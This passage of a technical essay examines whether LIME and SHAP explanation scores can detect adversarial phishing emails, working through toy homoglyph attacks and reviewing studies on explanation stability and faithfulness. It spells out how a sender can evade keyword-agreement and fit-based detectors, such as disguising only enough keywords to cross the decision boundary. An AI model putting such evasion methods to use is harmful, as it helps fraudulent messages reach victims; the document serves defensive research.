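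Such a rule also needs a comparison with other deletions, because removing any part of a text can change the output. The evaluation method *ICE* (2026) compares an explanation's tokens with random ones. Across 120 combinations of language models, reasoning tasks and metrics, its verdicts on comprehensiveness differed from those of ERASER in 44% of cases. In most of those cases, ERASER gave a good score even though random tokens did about as well. In Case B the comparison favours the rule, since deleting "account" or "password" instead raises the filter's probability that the message is legitimate from 0.73 to 0.95.

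The method can still raise false alarms, because an ordinary word with a negative weight can have the same effect as the disguised one. If "regards" had a weight of −2, removing it from the end of a colleague's note about an account password would also switch the classification to phishing.

### Signed and unsigned agreement

A designer might convert lookalike characters (homoglyphs) back to standard ones before comparing the explanation with the keyword list. In Case B this makes detection worse. The disguised word becomes "verify" again, and since its coefficient is as large as the others, the top three words are "verify", "account" and "password". Unsigned agreement is then 3/3, the highest possible score, even though the attack succeeded.

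The conversion fails because the filter applies it only to the explanation, after classifying the message. This hides the changed keyword, which was the only odd thing about the message. If the filter had converted the text before classifying it, "verify" would have added its usual 2 and the message would have scored 0.95.

The signs of the coefficients still show evidence of the manipulation. "Verify" should push towards phishing, but in this explanation it pushes away, with a coefficient of −0.24. Most of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* would probably have noticed, since 19 of the 25 regarded a mismatch in sign as a disagreement between explanations. One gave the example of a denied loan where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

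Sign agreement is 2/3 in Case B. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the average would not flag the message even though one of the three keywords has the wrong sign. A better rule flags the message if any reference keyword has a sizeable coefficient with the wrong sign. The rule ignores small coefficients because their signs can change with LIME's settings, as the sign for "came" did in Mardaoui and Garreau's example.

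In Case A the rule catches nothing, because after conversion "verify" is in the message with a coefficient of 0, which has no direction. A designer could flag keywords that are present but have no effect. However, real classifiers often give a keyword little weight in a particular context, and every such message would trigger the alarm.

### How many keywords the sender has to change

The toy generalises easily. Let a message contain n keywords of equal weight w, and let s be its logit before the attack, so that s > 0 means phishing. Each disguised keyword that counts for nothing lowers the logit by w. The sender needs to push it below zero, which takes

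$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{s}{w} \right\rfloor + 1$$

changes, the smallest whole number above s/w. If the explanation lists as many words as there were keywords, agreement is then

$$\text{FA} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

In Case A, s/w is 0.5, so one change is enough and agreement is 2/3. For a message with n = 10, w = 2 and s = 3, s/w is 1.5, so the sender has to change two keywords and agreement is 0.8. In this strategy, called partial keyword preservation, the sender disguises only enough keywords to cross the boundary, and the rest keep the explanation looking familiar.

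Checking fewer words makes the attack harder to detect. If the detector checks the top five words of the ten-keyword message, the eight intact keywords are enough to fill all five places, and agreement is 5/5 before and after the attack. Agreement drops only when fewer than five working keywords remain.

The formula also shows when a threshold works. Suppose the classifier needs at least r keywords to call a message phishing. The sender leaves r − 1 keywords unchanged, so agreement is (r − 1)/n, and a threshold of 0.5 catches the attack only if n is greater than 2(r − 1). With the starting value of −5 from Case A, r is 3. A message with ten keywords then has a logit of 15, and the sender has to change eight keywords, which lowers agreement to 0.2. So the check works against messages with many more keywords than the classifier needs, and a sender can avoid it by using fewer keywords.

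A disguised word with a negative weight makes the sender's task easier still. If each disguised word has weight −u, every change lowers the logit by w + u, and the number of changes needed, m, is the smallest whole number above s/(w + u). Case B has s = 3, w = 2 and u = 2, so one change is enough. If the disguised word had zero weight, the sender would have needed two changes, and the resulting agreement of 1/3 would have triggered the alarm.

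Keywords rarely have equal weights, which also helps the sender. If "verify" has a weight of 4 and the other two keywords have weights of 1 each, the clean message in Case A still has a logit of 1, but disguising "verify" lowers it to −3, a phishing probability of 0.05. Agreement is still 2/3, although the message has lost two thirds of its keyword weight. Weighting each keyword by its importance would lower the agreement score to 2/6 and catch this attack, but it would not help in the ten-keyword example, where 16 of the 20 points of weight remain.

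Surrogate fit changes more in longer messages than in Case A. For the ten-keyword message with s = 3, the alteration lowers R² from 0.30 to 0.15 with the toy's copies, and from 0.58 to 0.40 with LIME's deletion rule in a long text. Most copies lose so many keywords that their probability is close to zero, and a straight line fits these outputs badly. But an honest message with eight of these keywords has the same low R² as the altered one.

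### When no working keyword is left

Disguising more words does not necessarily make a message easier to catch. If the sender disguises all three words in Case A, every copy has a logit of −5, whichever words LIME deletes. The output is therefore always 0.007, and every coefficient is zero. The surrogate's error and the variation in the outputs are both zero, so R² is undefined.

According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a standard Python function for this measure, by default replaces the undefined value with 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 if they aren't. In one of the documentation's examples, the outputs are constant, a single prediction is off by 0.00000001, and the result is 0.0. A detector that uses 1 − R² could therefore rate this message as entirely normal or as maximally suspicious, depending on a rounding error. It should check the variance of the outputs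 first and treat a constant output as a separate case.

Agreement is 0 after all three changes, but it is also 0 for ordinary mail such as "Lunch is at noon on Friday", which contains none of the keywords and so has the same constant output of 0.007. A rule that flags agreement below 0.5 would flag this message and every other one without keywords, and it would miss the phishing message in which the sender disguised only "verify".

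In Case A, honest messages that the filter labels legitimate contain zero, one or two keywords and have an agreement of 0, 1/3 or 2/3 respectively. The altered message has an agreement of 2/3. If low agreement counts as suspicious, the altered message never ranks as more suspicious than an honest one, and it ties only with those that contain two keywords. If a share q of these honest messages contain two keywords, the ROC AUC is q/2, which cannot exceed 0.5.

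Reversing the score gives an AUC of 1 − q/2, which is close to perfect if few honest messages contain two keywords. But this detector only counts working keywords, and the classifier's own probability already reflects that count. That probability is 0.007 with none, 0.05 with one and 0.27 with two. Flagging every message with a phishing probability between 0.2 and 0.5 would give the same result without 5,000 extra queries. An explanation does add information in Case B. The altered message has the same probability of 0.27 as an honest message with one keyword, but its explanation shows two keywords raising the phishing probability and one strange word lowering it.

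### How far the toy resembles a real filter

The closest real counterpart to the toy model is a logistic regression on word counts, which also adds up weights and applies σ. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained one on 82,255 emails, using TF-IDF values for single words and pairs of adjacent words. The top features in explanations of its predictions for altered emails included "click", "account", "http" and "thanks", much as the toy model assumes.

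TF-IDF vectors are usually scaled to a fixed length, so when a disguised word no longer matches the vocabulary, the values of the other words rise. In a message of eight equally weighted words, they rise by about 7%, which makes up for some of the evidence the sender removed. But disguising a word also removes the word pairs that contain it, so the sender may remove more evidence than the word's own weight.

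Ahmed and Pourmoafi also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small neural language model that reads words in context. Its explanations for the same emails spread their weight over names and context-dependent words, and it shared no top features with the logistic regression. A list of phishing keywords taken from one model would therefore agree poorly with the other model's explanations, with or without an attack.

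Accuracy fell from above 98% to about 64% for both models on a test set of 275 emails that included altered ones. Unlike the error in the toy example, most of these errors were legitimate emails labelled phishing. The logistic regression mislabelled 78 of 112 legitimate emails and 21 of 163 phishing emails, and DistilBERT mislabelled 85 and 15 respectively. When a legitimate email is wrongly labelled phishing, the reference list belongs to the predicted class, and agreement would be low if the altered words had nothing to do with phishing. Low agreement is a useful warning in that situation, but an attacker trying to get a phishing message delivered has no reason to cause this kind of error.

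## Tests in which the right features are known

In the toy example we could tell whether an explanation was right because we had chosen the classifier's weights. A trained classifier learns its weights, but a researcher can plant a feature in its training data or in one input, check that the classifier depends on it, and see whether LIME finds it. A weaker test compares the words LIME selects with words that people or a language model have marked as important.

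### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues ran several such tests when they introduced LIME. In the most direct one, they trained the logistic regressions and decision trees described earlier on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. With 15,000 perturbed copies per review and ten words per explanation, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets. An alternative procedure, which deletes words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on the trees because deleting a single word often left a tree's output unchanged.

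In the best-known test, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the ten were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

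The explanations clearly helped, although nearly half the students had suspected snow without them, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The experiment bears only loosely on detecting attacks, because the fault was in the classifier and affected every snowy picture, and because people did the judging.

The simulated trust test is closer to an automatic check. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 25% of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if the classifier's answer changed when they removed all of those features from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation. It discounted any untrustworthy features that appeared there, and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed as a result. They scored each method by its F1 on the trustworthy predictions, averaged over 100 runs.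 LIME beat three alternatives on all four classifiers (logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a random forest) and on both sets of reviews.

F1 on the trustworthy predictions is a lenient measure for our purpose. If 80% of predictions were trustworthy, a user who trusted all of them would get an F1 of 0.89 without identifying any untrustworthy predictions.

The bigger limitation is that the simulated user starts with a complete list of the bad features. An attacker's altered string is unlikely to be on a list drawn up beforehand. A filter could list a whole category, such as every word that mixes alphabets, and this would work in Case B of the toy example. There the surrogate gives the altered message a phishing probability of 0.33, which rises to 0.57 without the disguised word's coefficient. However, a filter that can recognise such words could also flag them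 directly, with no explanation. The message in Case A would still get through, and the test wouldn't count that as a failure, because deleting a word that has no effect leaves the label "legitimate" unchanged, and the simulation defines such a prediction as trustworthy.

### Planted words in neural classifiers

Most of the 2016 text classifiers worked on word counts, whereas *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested two neural networks that read words in order, an LSTM and BERT. To create examples where the right features were known, the researchers inserted made-up marker words at random positions in examples from a real dataset and used the markers to set each label. In the simplest version, one marker decides the label. In the others, a marker counts only if a second one is present, or the order of two markers decides the label. These synthetic examples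 made each training set 20% larger.

The researchers then checked that the networks used the markers. On test sets where every example contained them, accuracy was at least 99.7%, while the same networks trained on the original data scored 50%. Nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label, so a faithful explanation must rank the markers first. An explanation's score is the share of its top k words that are markers, where k is the number of markers. This is feature agreement with a reference list that is certain to be correct.

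Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. The results were very similar in another version of the test, where the inserted marker word always contradicted the original label. That version looks a lot like an attack, since one inserted word overrides the label that the rest of the text supports.

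In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets for the same purpose and found deficiencies in three common kinds of explanation: saliency maps (importance scores for the parts of an input), rationales (excerpts that a model selects as the basis for its prediction) and attention weights. They recommend testing new methods against a known answer before deploying them.

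### One planted segment of sound

The most direct test of surrogate fit is the audio study mentioned in the worked calculation, *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. Its classifier is a neural network that decides whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. The network reads a spectrogram, an image of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The researchers divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangular segments, which LIME treated as it treats words in text. LIME made 8,192 copies of each excerpt, replacing the removed segments with an average value.

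The researchers first drew shapes on the spectrograms of excerpts without singing until the network classified them as containing singing. In the examples they show, LIME picked out the drawings, and R² was fairly high. A person who looked at these explanations would see at once that something was wrong with the input. But a detector that uses 1 − R² would rate the input as unsuspicious, because the surrogate closely fits the network's wrong prediction.

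The later experiments used alterations that people are not meant to notice. A standard attack adjusted each excerpt in small steps until the network's label changed, and the researchers drew 20 successful cases from each of 16 songs. The alteration was usually spread over the whole spectrogram, so they divided the alteration into the same 20 segments and kept only the strongest one. In some excerpts that segment alone was enough to change the label, which gave them cases with one known cause.

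They used LIME to pick the most important segment in each of these cases, and it picked the right one in fewer than half. A random pick would be right one time in 20, so LIME may well do much better than chance.

These cases are the source of the result mentioned earlier, that the R² values of right and wrong explanations overlap strongly.

A fit-based flag can detect an attack only if the attack spoils the explanation and the spoiled explanation fits poorly. The audio study tests the second condition on inputs that are all adversarial and whose correct explanations are known, and it finds a very weak link between wrong explanations and poor fit. As an illustration, suppose that R² followed a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong explanations, with the mean for wrong ones 0.3 standard deviations lower (an invented figure, since the study reports the overlap as a plot). A threshold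 that rejects 5% of the right explanations would then reject about 9% of the wrong ones.

The study didn't compare adversarial excerpts with ordinary ones, so it doesn't rule out that attacks lower R² in some other way, such as by making the network's response less linear. In that case R² would be measuring curvature, which also varies among ordinary inputs, as the theory of fit suggests. The study also used an audio network, attack and segments, so some details of the result may not carry over to words.

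### Evidence added and evidence taken away

The audio study also contains a pattern that it discusses only briefly but that matters a good deal for phishing. In one experiment, the researchers added only some segments of the alteration to the clean excerpt and counted how often the label still changed. If LIME had correctly identified the cause, the segments it chose should have been enough to change the label.

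| Change of label | LIME's top three segments | All segments with a positive LIME weight | The same number of segments, chosen by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | 53% / 41% | 86% / 91% | 99% / 98% |
| Singing to no singing | 21% / 32% | 49% / 44% | 74% / 55% |

The first figure in each cell is for attacks on the raw audio and the second is for attacks on the spectrogram. Choosing segments by the strength of the alteration beat LIME in every case, but a detector in use can't do that because it doesn't have the clean excerpt.

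LIME did worse in the second row, where the attack had to hide singing. Choosing by strength also worked less well there, so part of the gap is not due to LIME. The rest could have the same cause as the zero coefficient in Case A. If the attack has wiped out the traces of a voice in one segment, replacing that segment with an average value changes little, and LIME gives it little weight because the segment matters only in comparison with the original sound.

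*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar gap for SHAP. It uses 100 pairs of inputs that differ by one edit and tests whether SHAP ranks the edited features above randomly chosen ones. The ROC AUC of this ranking was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it removed something. The result is only suggestive for LIME on text because the features were not words. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features.

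Still, the planted features that LIME and related methods must find in these tests are nearly always additions, such as snow, marker words or shapes on a spectrogram. A sender who disguises "password" removes evidence from the classifier's input. Good results on planted words are therefore better evidence about attacks like Case B, where the new string itself affects the prediction, than about attacks like Case A.

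### Words marked by people

Planting features requires control over the training data or the input. The more common way to test explanations of text is to ask people which words justify the label and compare their choices with the explanation. *LIME-LLM* does this for BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The score is again a ROC AUC, but it compares words within a text instead of whole inputs, so it is the chance that a word people marked gets a higher weight than one they didn't.

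| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| *LIME-LLM* | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated gradients needs access to the network's internals. The last row is a version of LIME that writes fluent copies. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the text with some words masked and fills the gaps, leaving the other words unchanged. It tries to keep the label in half of the copies and to change it in the other half. The method needs only 20 copies per text, and the paper reports gains over standard LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%.

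LIME's AUC of 0.255 on grammar means that it consistently ranked the marked words low. Reversing its ranking would give about 0.75, better than anything in the table, and reversing its hate speech ranking would give 0.66, also the best in its column. The paper attributes the grammar result to random word deletion, which breaks every sentence and so leaves no signal in the copies, but a lack of signal would give an AUC of 0.5. SHAP also deletes words, and it didn't fall below 0.5 on any task.

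All three figures may come from a failure to tell LIME which class to explain, but this is a guess. LIME's software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and in the grammar dataset class 1 is "acceptable". All 50 test sentences were unacceptable, so the offending words would count against the explained class and rank last. The hate speech test left out the "normal" texts, so the same would happen there if LIME had explained "normal". The sentiment texts were half positive and half negative, so good and bad rankings would average out near 0.5. The description of the baseline mentions default parameters but doesn't specify the class. It also gives the default bandwidth as 0.75, although the default for text is 0.25, so the settings are uncertain anyway.

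The gains from fluent copies are therefore hard to read. Against SHAP they are 0.15, 0.11 and 0.05, and with GPT-4.1 writing the copies instead of Claude they shrink to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03. With 50 texts per task, differences that small could easily come from the choice of texts. (The paper's narrow intervals for LIME cover only variation across random seeds.)

The language model also gives the fluent method some help. When it writes copies meant to change the label, it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so the sampling already reflects part of the answer. According to the main text, two people independently marked the sentiment and grammar texts to make the reference. According to the appendix, two people checked marks that a language model had drafted, after an earlier Claude model had proved best at drafting them. If the appendix is right,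 one family of models helped to write both the copies and the reference.

Fluent copies also cause practical problems for a detector. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each. A competing method, which has a language model paraphrase the whole text, failed on 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. A detector for toxic or fraudulent messages would often run into this problem.

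This comparison used only texts that the classifier got right, because the researchers wanted to explain valid decisions. A detector, however, has to deal with texts that the classifier gets wrong.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested LIME on a larger scale. A guardrail is a classifier that screens the prompts people send to a language model, and theirs labels a prompt safe or unsafe and also marks the words that make it unsafe. As a baseline they applied LIME to an ordinary prompt classifier, with 1,500 copies per prompt and up to 25 words per explanation, and chose the cut-off for a word's weight on separate data so that LIME did as well as possible. F1 on the unsafe words, for the larger of their two classifiers, was as follows:

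| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Word tagger trained on marked words | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Guardrail | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The classifier that LIME was explaining had an F1 of 0.87 on the first two sets and 0.75 on the third. So it usually classified prompts correctly, but the words LIME selected overlapped little with the reference.

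The reference words came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu had the model explain why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, whatever the true label. They kept only the words named in both explanations, and only if the model did not accept the false premise. One expert marked 50 prompts from each set by hand, and agreement with the model was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) between 0.44 and 0.55. Most disagreements were about how long the marked phrase should be. For example, the model marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

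Unlike LIME and SHAP, the guardrail and the word tagger learned from labels made in this way. This probably explains most of the gap in the table, since a model trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's choices will match them better than a method that relies only on the classifier. Islam and Surdeanu also checked their own explanations by masking the top three words, which cut the large guardrail's F1 on AEGIS2.0 from 0.88 to 0.38. They didn't publish the same check for LIME's words or for randomly chosen words, so it's difficult to say how much of the drop is specific to the words the guardrail marked.

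### What people find plausible and what the model used

All comparisons with marked words face a basic objection, which is that a faithful explanation may not look plausible to people. If the classifier used words other than the ones people marked, a LIME explanation that correctly names the words it used gets a low score.

Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, which learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If a long review complains about the plot and ends with such a rating, a reader might mark "tedious" and "badly acted" as the important words, but a faithful explanation would list the rating. The audio study warns, conversely, that explanations which look reasonable can hide the real cause, and quotes an earlier paper's remark that adversarial examples themselves show how far human and machine reasoning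 can differ.

The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same change to LIME. *Double Trouble* (2021) used BERT to replace words in LIME's copies instead of deleting them, an earlier form of the fluent copies described above. The explanations didn't improve in the comparison with human annotations, but they improved consistently on measures based on ROAR, which removes the top-ranked words from the data, retrains the classifier and measures how much accuracy it loses.

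The objection is strong if the question is whether LIME explains the classifier faithfully. The scores of 0.51 and 0.32 can't show that LIME is unfaithful. They also don't contradict the 90% recall found in 2016, because that test measured recall against the words the classifiers actually used, and those classifiers were much simpler.

A detector based on feature agreement raises an alarm whenever LIME's words differ from the reference. Low scores on ordinary, correctly classified texts therefore mean false alarms, such as honest messages sent to quarantine, whether LIME misrepresented the classifier or the classifier used unusual words.

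The sentiment texts average about 20 words, of which annotators marked about three. If LIME's ranking were no better than chance, as an AUC of 0.51 suggests, its top five words would often include none of the marked ones, and even the most cautious rule, which flags a text only if there is no overlap, would have a false positive rate of about 40%. If the AUC is low only because LIME explained the wrong class, a detector that explains the predicted class would do better, but the published figures don't show how much better. The designer would have to measure agreement on ordinary traffic, for the classifier in use, before choosing a threshold.

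## Variation between runs, models and wordings

Explanation scores vary even without an attack. LIME samples perturbed copies of the input at random, ordinary users make typos and rephrase their messages, operators replace one classifier with another, and classifiers make mistakes on their own. A detection threshold has to allow for this variation, because every ordinary message that crosses it is a false positive.

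### Two explanations of the same text

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text and classifier stay the same. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on film reviews (230 tokens on average), descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens) and short texts labelled for gender bias (11 tokens). They then ran LIME with between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed copies of each text and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000.

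The average similarity was 82% for the gender-bias texts, 84% for the symptoms and 71.5% for the film reviews. These figures reflect both the number of copies and the random draw, since changing the number also changes the draw. For film reviews with fewer than 4,000 copies, even a slight change in the number gave a clearly different explanation.

In a separate baseline, only the random sampling varied between runs. On film reviews, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, so a new run replaces nearly one of the five words on average. If the replaced word is a keyword and the new one is not, a feature agreement of 3/5 drops to 2/5. A threshold between those two values would flag the review in one run and pass it in the next.

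A rough calculation shows why long texts vary more. If all copies count equally, the random error in a word's coefficient in a long text is about σ√(6/n), where n is the number of copies and σ is the typical size of the surrogate's prediction errors. With σ = 0.1 and 5,000 copies, the error is about 0.0035. That hardly matters for a keyword with a coefficient of 0.2, but a long review can have dozens of words with coefficients of a few thousandths, so their order is largely due to chance. If the classifier relies a little on many words, some of these will reach the top five.

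Using ten times as many perturbed copies reduces the error only by a factor of about three. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), explanations of reports of up to 3,000 tokens changed from run to run with 5,000 copies. Stable explanations took about 50,000 copies, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Fixing the random seed also removes the differences between runs, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes. But a fixed seed only repeats the same random draw, so a filter that flags a legitimate message because of an unlucky draw will flag it every time.

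### Measuring how alike two lists are

Feature agreement ignores the order of the words, so Burger and colleagues use rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to changes near the top of the list. For two ranked lists A and B,

$$\text{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here A_{:d} is the top d words of A, k is the length of the lists, and the fraction is the share of words that the two top-d lists have in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. At p = 0.5 the first term has half the weight, and at p = 0.9 it has a tenth. For two identical lists the sum is 1 − p^k, which is less than 1, so software usually assumes that the overlap at rank k continues beyond the end of the lists.

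*Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI* (Burger, 2025) gives an example in which a patient describes a rash. LIME's ranked list for the original text is rash, body, worried, really, sick, feeling, over. Changing three words of the text gives body, rash, alarmed, feeling, sickly, over, real. The two lists have different first words but the same top two, and they share two of their top three. At p = 0.5 their rank-biased overlap (RBO) is about 0.4, mostly because "rash" and "body" have swapped places.

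### Rewording that keeps the prediction

XAIFooler, the method that Burger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for harmless-looking rewordings that change the explanation as much as possible. It works as follows:

1. It sets aside common function words and the top k words of the original explanation.
2. It orders the remaining words by how much the prediction changes when each is deleted.
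3. It tries to replace each word in turn with a near-synonym of the same part of speech.
4. It keeps a replacement only if the RBO between the old and new explanations falls, the predicted class stays the same and the meaning stays close to the original.

In one example, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh in the explanation of a diagnosis but did not change the diagnosis. The table shows the share of top words that remained in the top k, averaged over the three classifiers.

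| Texts | k | Same text, new sampling | Random rewording | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender bias | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

XAIFooler more than doubled the change that sampling alone produces, measured by how many places words move in the ranking. The difference would be smaller for a detector that counts overlapping words. On film reviews, 17% of the top words drop out with no change to the text, and 27% drop out after a deliberate search for the worst rewording. Random rewording, which is closer to what honest writers do, adds little to the change from sampling on the two longer kinds of text.

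XAIFooler can change up to 10% of a text's words or three words, whichever is greater. Three words is over a quarter of an 11-word text. The altered texts also read less naturally. They were two to four times as unpredictable as the originals to GPT-2, the language model Burger and colleagues used to measure fluency. XAIFooler does not change the classifier's prediction, unlike the attacks discussed later, which change the prediction and disguise the explanation together.

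### Do the usual measures exaggerate?

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, argue that the choice of similarity measure can make LIME look much less stable than it is. They repeated the XAIFooler search on DistilBERT using different measures to guide it, and counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity below a threshold. They left out the film reviews because the search would have taken about 125 days on one GPU.

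They then rescored the successful attacks with a version of each measure that gives partial credit for synonyms. The credit comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. In the rash example, "worried" and "alarmed" now count as a partial match, and the Jaccard index rises from 0.40 to 0.64. At a threshold of 50%, the success rates were:

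| Measure | Symptoms, standard | Symptoms, with synonym credit | Gender bias, standard | Gender bias, with synonym credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% | 88% | 0% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% | 83% | 2% |
| Kendall's tau distance | 100% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% | 28% | 14% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

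Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Kendall's tau distance, as these papers define it, counts the ranks at which the two lists hold different words, so one new word at the top can shift every other word and bring the similarity to zero. Burger and colleagues attribute the nearly 100% success rate under Kendall's tau to LIME's own sampling noise, and they are surely right that the measure is useless here.

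The attack's success rate under the Jaccard index fell from 98% to 8%, which exaggerates the change in similarity. The search only has to get below the threshold, so the final similarity is usually just under it, and a small increase turns success into failure. Burger's companion paper on the same experiment reports that the average Jaccard index for the symptom texts rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The search was not designed to beat the new measures, so an attack designed against them might succeed more often.

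The synonym credit can also overstate the similarity between two lists. In the rash example, it raises the RBO at p = 0.5 from 0.40 to 0.88. Half of the weight at that setting belongs to the first word, which is "rash" in one list and "body" in the other, so the RBO can exceed 0.5 only if the measure treats the two as near-equivalents. They aren't synonyms, and the rewording changed neither word.

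The RBO results at p = 0.5 are the steadiest evidence in the table, since the credit doesn't change them. Between 25% and 40% of the attempts cut the similarity to less than half.

Comparing explanations with a keyword list involves the same trade-off. Exact matching penalises an honest sender who writes "passcode" instead of "password", while matching by embeddings may accept words that merely occur in similar contexts.

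### Models that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

An operator may replace a classifier with an equally accurate one and keep the old threshold. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, mostly tables of numbers. He then compared the models' SHAP values on the inputs where all five made the same prediction (68.3% of the total).

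The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, ρ was below 0.5. In 76.8%, the two models differed on at least one of the top three features. The average ρ was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Disagreement was more common on a dataset of 856 features derived from text, where more than 60% of the comparisons fell below 0.5. In a smaller test on five datasets, LIME showed the same pattern, but the average ρ for two tree models was only 0.08 higher than for a tree model and the logistic regression, instead of 0.26 higher.

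So the mismatch between Ahmed and Pourmoafi's two phishing classifiers, which shared no top features, is probably not an isolated case.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for a single input, the average correlation over all pairs of k models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_i(x),\varphi_j(x)\big)$$

where φ_i(x) is the list of SHAP values from model i. A score above 0.7 means that the explanation is probably stable, a score from 0.5 to 0.7 makes it tentative, and below 0.5 no single explanation should count as definitive. To check these cut-offs, Thackshanaramana computed the score from four models and compared the result with the fifth. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases below 0.5. He calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees.

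This score would make a poor attack detector. A rule that flagged every input scoring 0.7 or below would flag about three quarters of ordinary inputs. Calculating the score also requires several trained models, and most filters have only one.

### Typing errors and model families

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested how often everyday noise changes which word an explanation ranks as most important. The noise consisted of swapped letters, deleted letters, deleted words, shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with four larger generative models from the Qwen and Llama families, in 64,800 cases. They measured each word's importance by deleting it and recording the fall in the predicted class's probability, which, unlike LIME, involves no random sampling.

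The explanation's top word changed in about 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 8% to 15% for the generative models. For the two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, the rate was still 47% among cases where the prediction did not change. Deleting words changed their top word in 83% of cases and shuffling words did so in 69%, but synonyms and back-translation did so in only about 3%. If the six kinds of noise are weighted equally, these averages imply a rate of roughly 60% for swapped or deleted letters.

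That last figure matters most for detecting homoglyphs (lookalike characters). Typos and homoglyphs both turn a known word into an unfamiliar string, so a detector that reacts to one will often react to the other.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 cases with BERT. The top word changed in 74% of them, against 59% for deletion on the same cases. The greater stability of the large models may be partly an artefact, because the method picks the leftmost word when several tie for first place. A very confident model may give almost the same probability whichever word is missing, so the method would keep picking the first word of the text.

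### A deletion score that barely moves

Deletion fidelity has a different problem, which is that its normal level depends heavily on the classifier. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, with 83 features each. They replaced the top k features with their averages and computed

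$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With LIME and three features removed, the score was 0.88 for a random forest, 0.98 for a neural network and 0.62 for XGBoost, although all three models had a ROC AUC above 0.99. A threshold that suits one would fail on the others.

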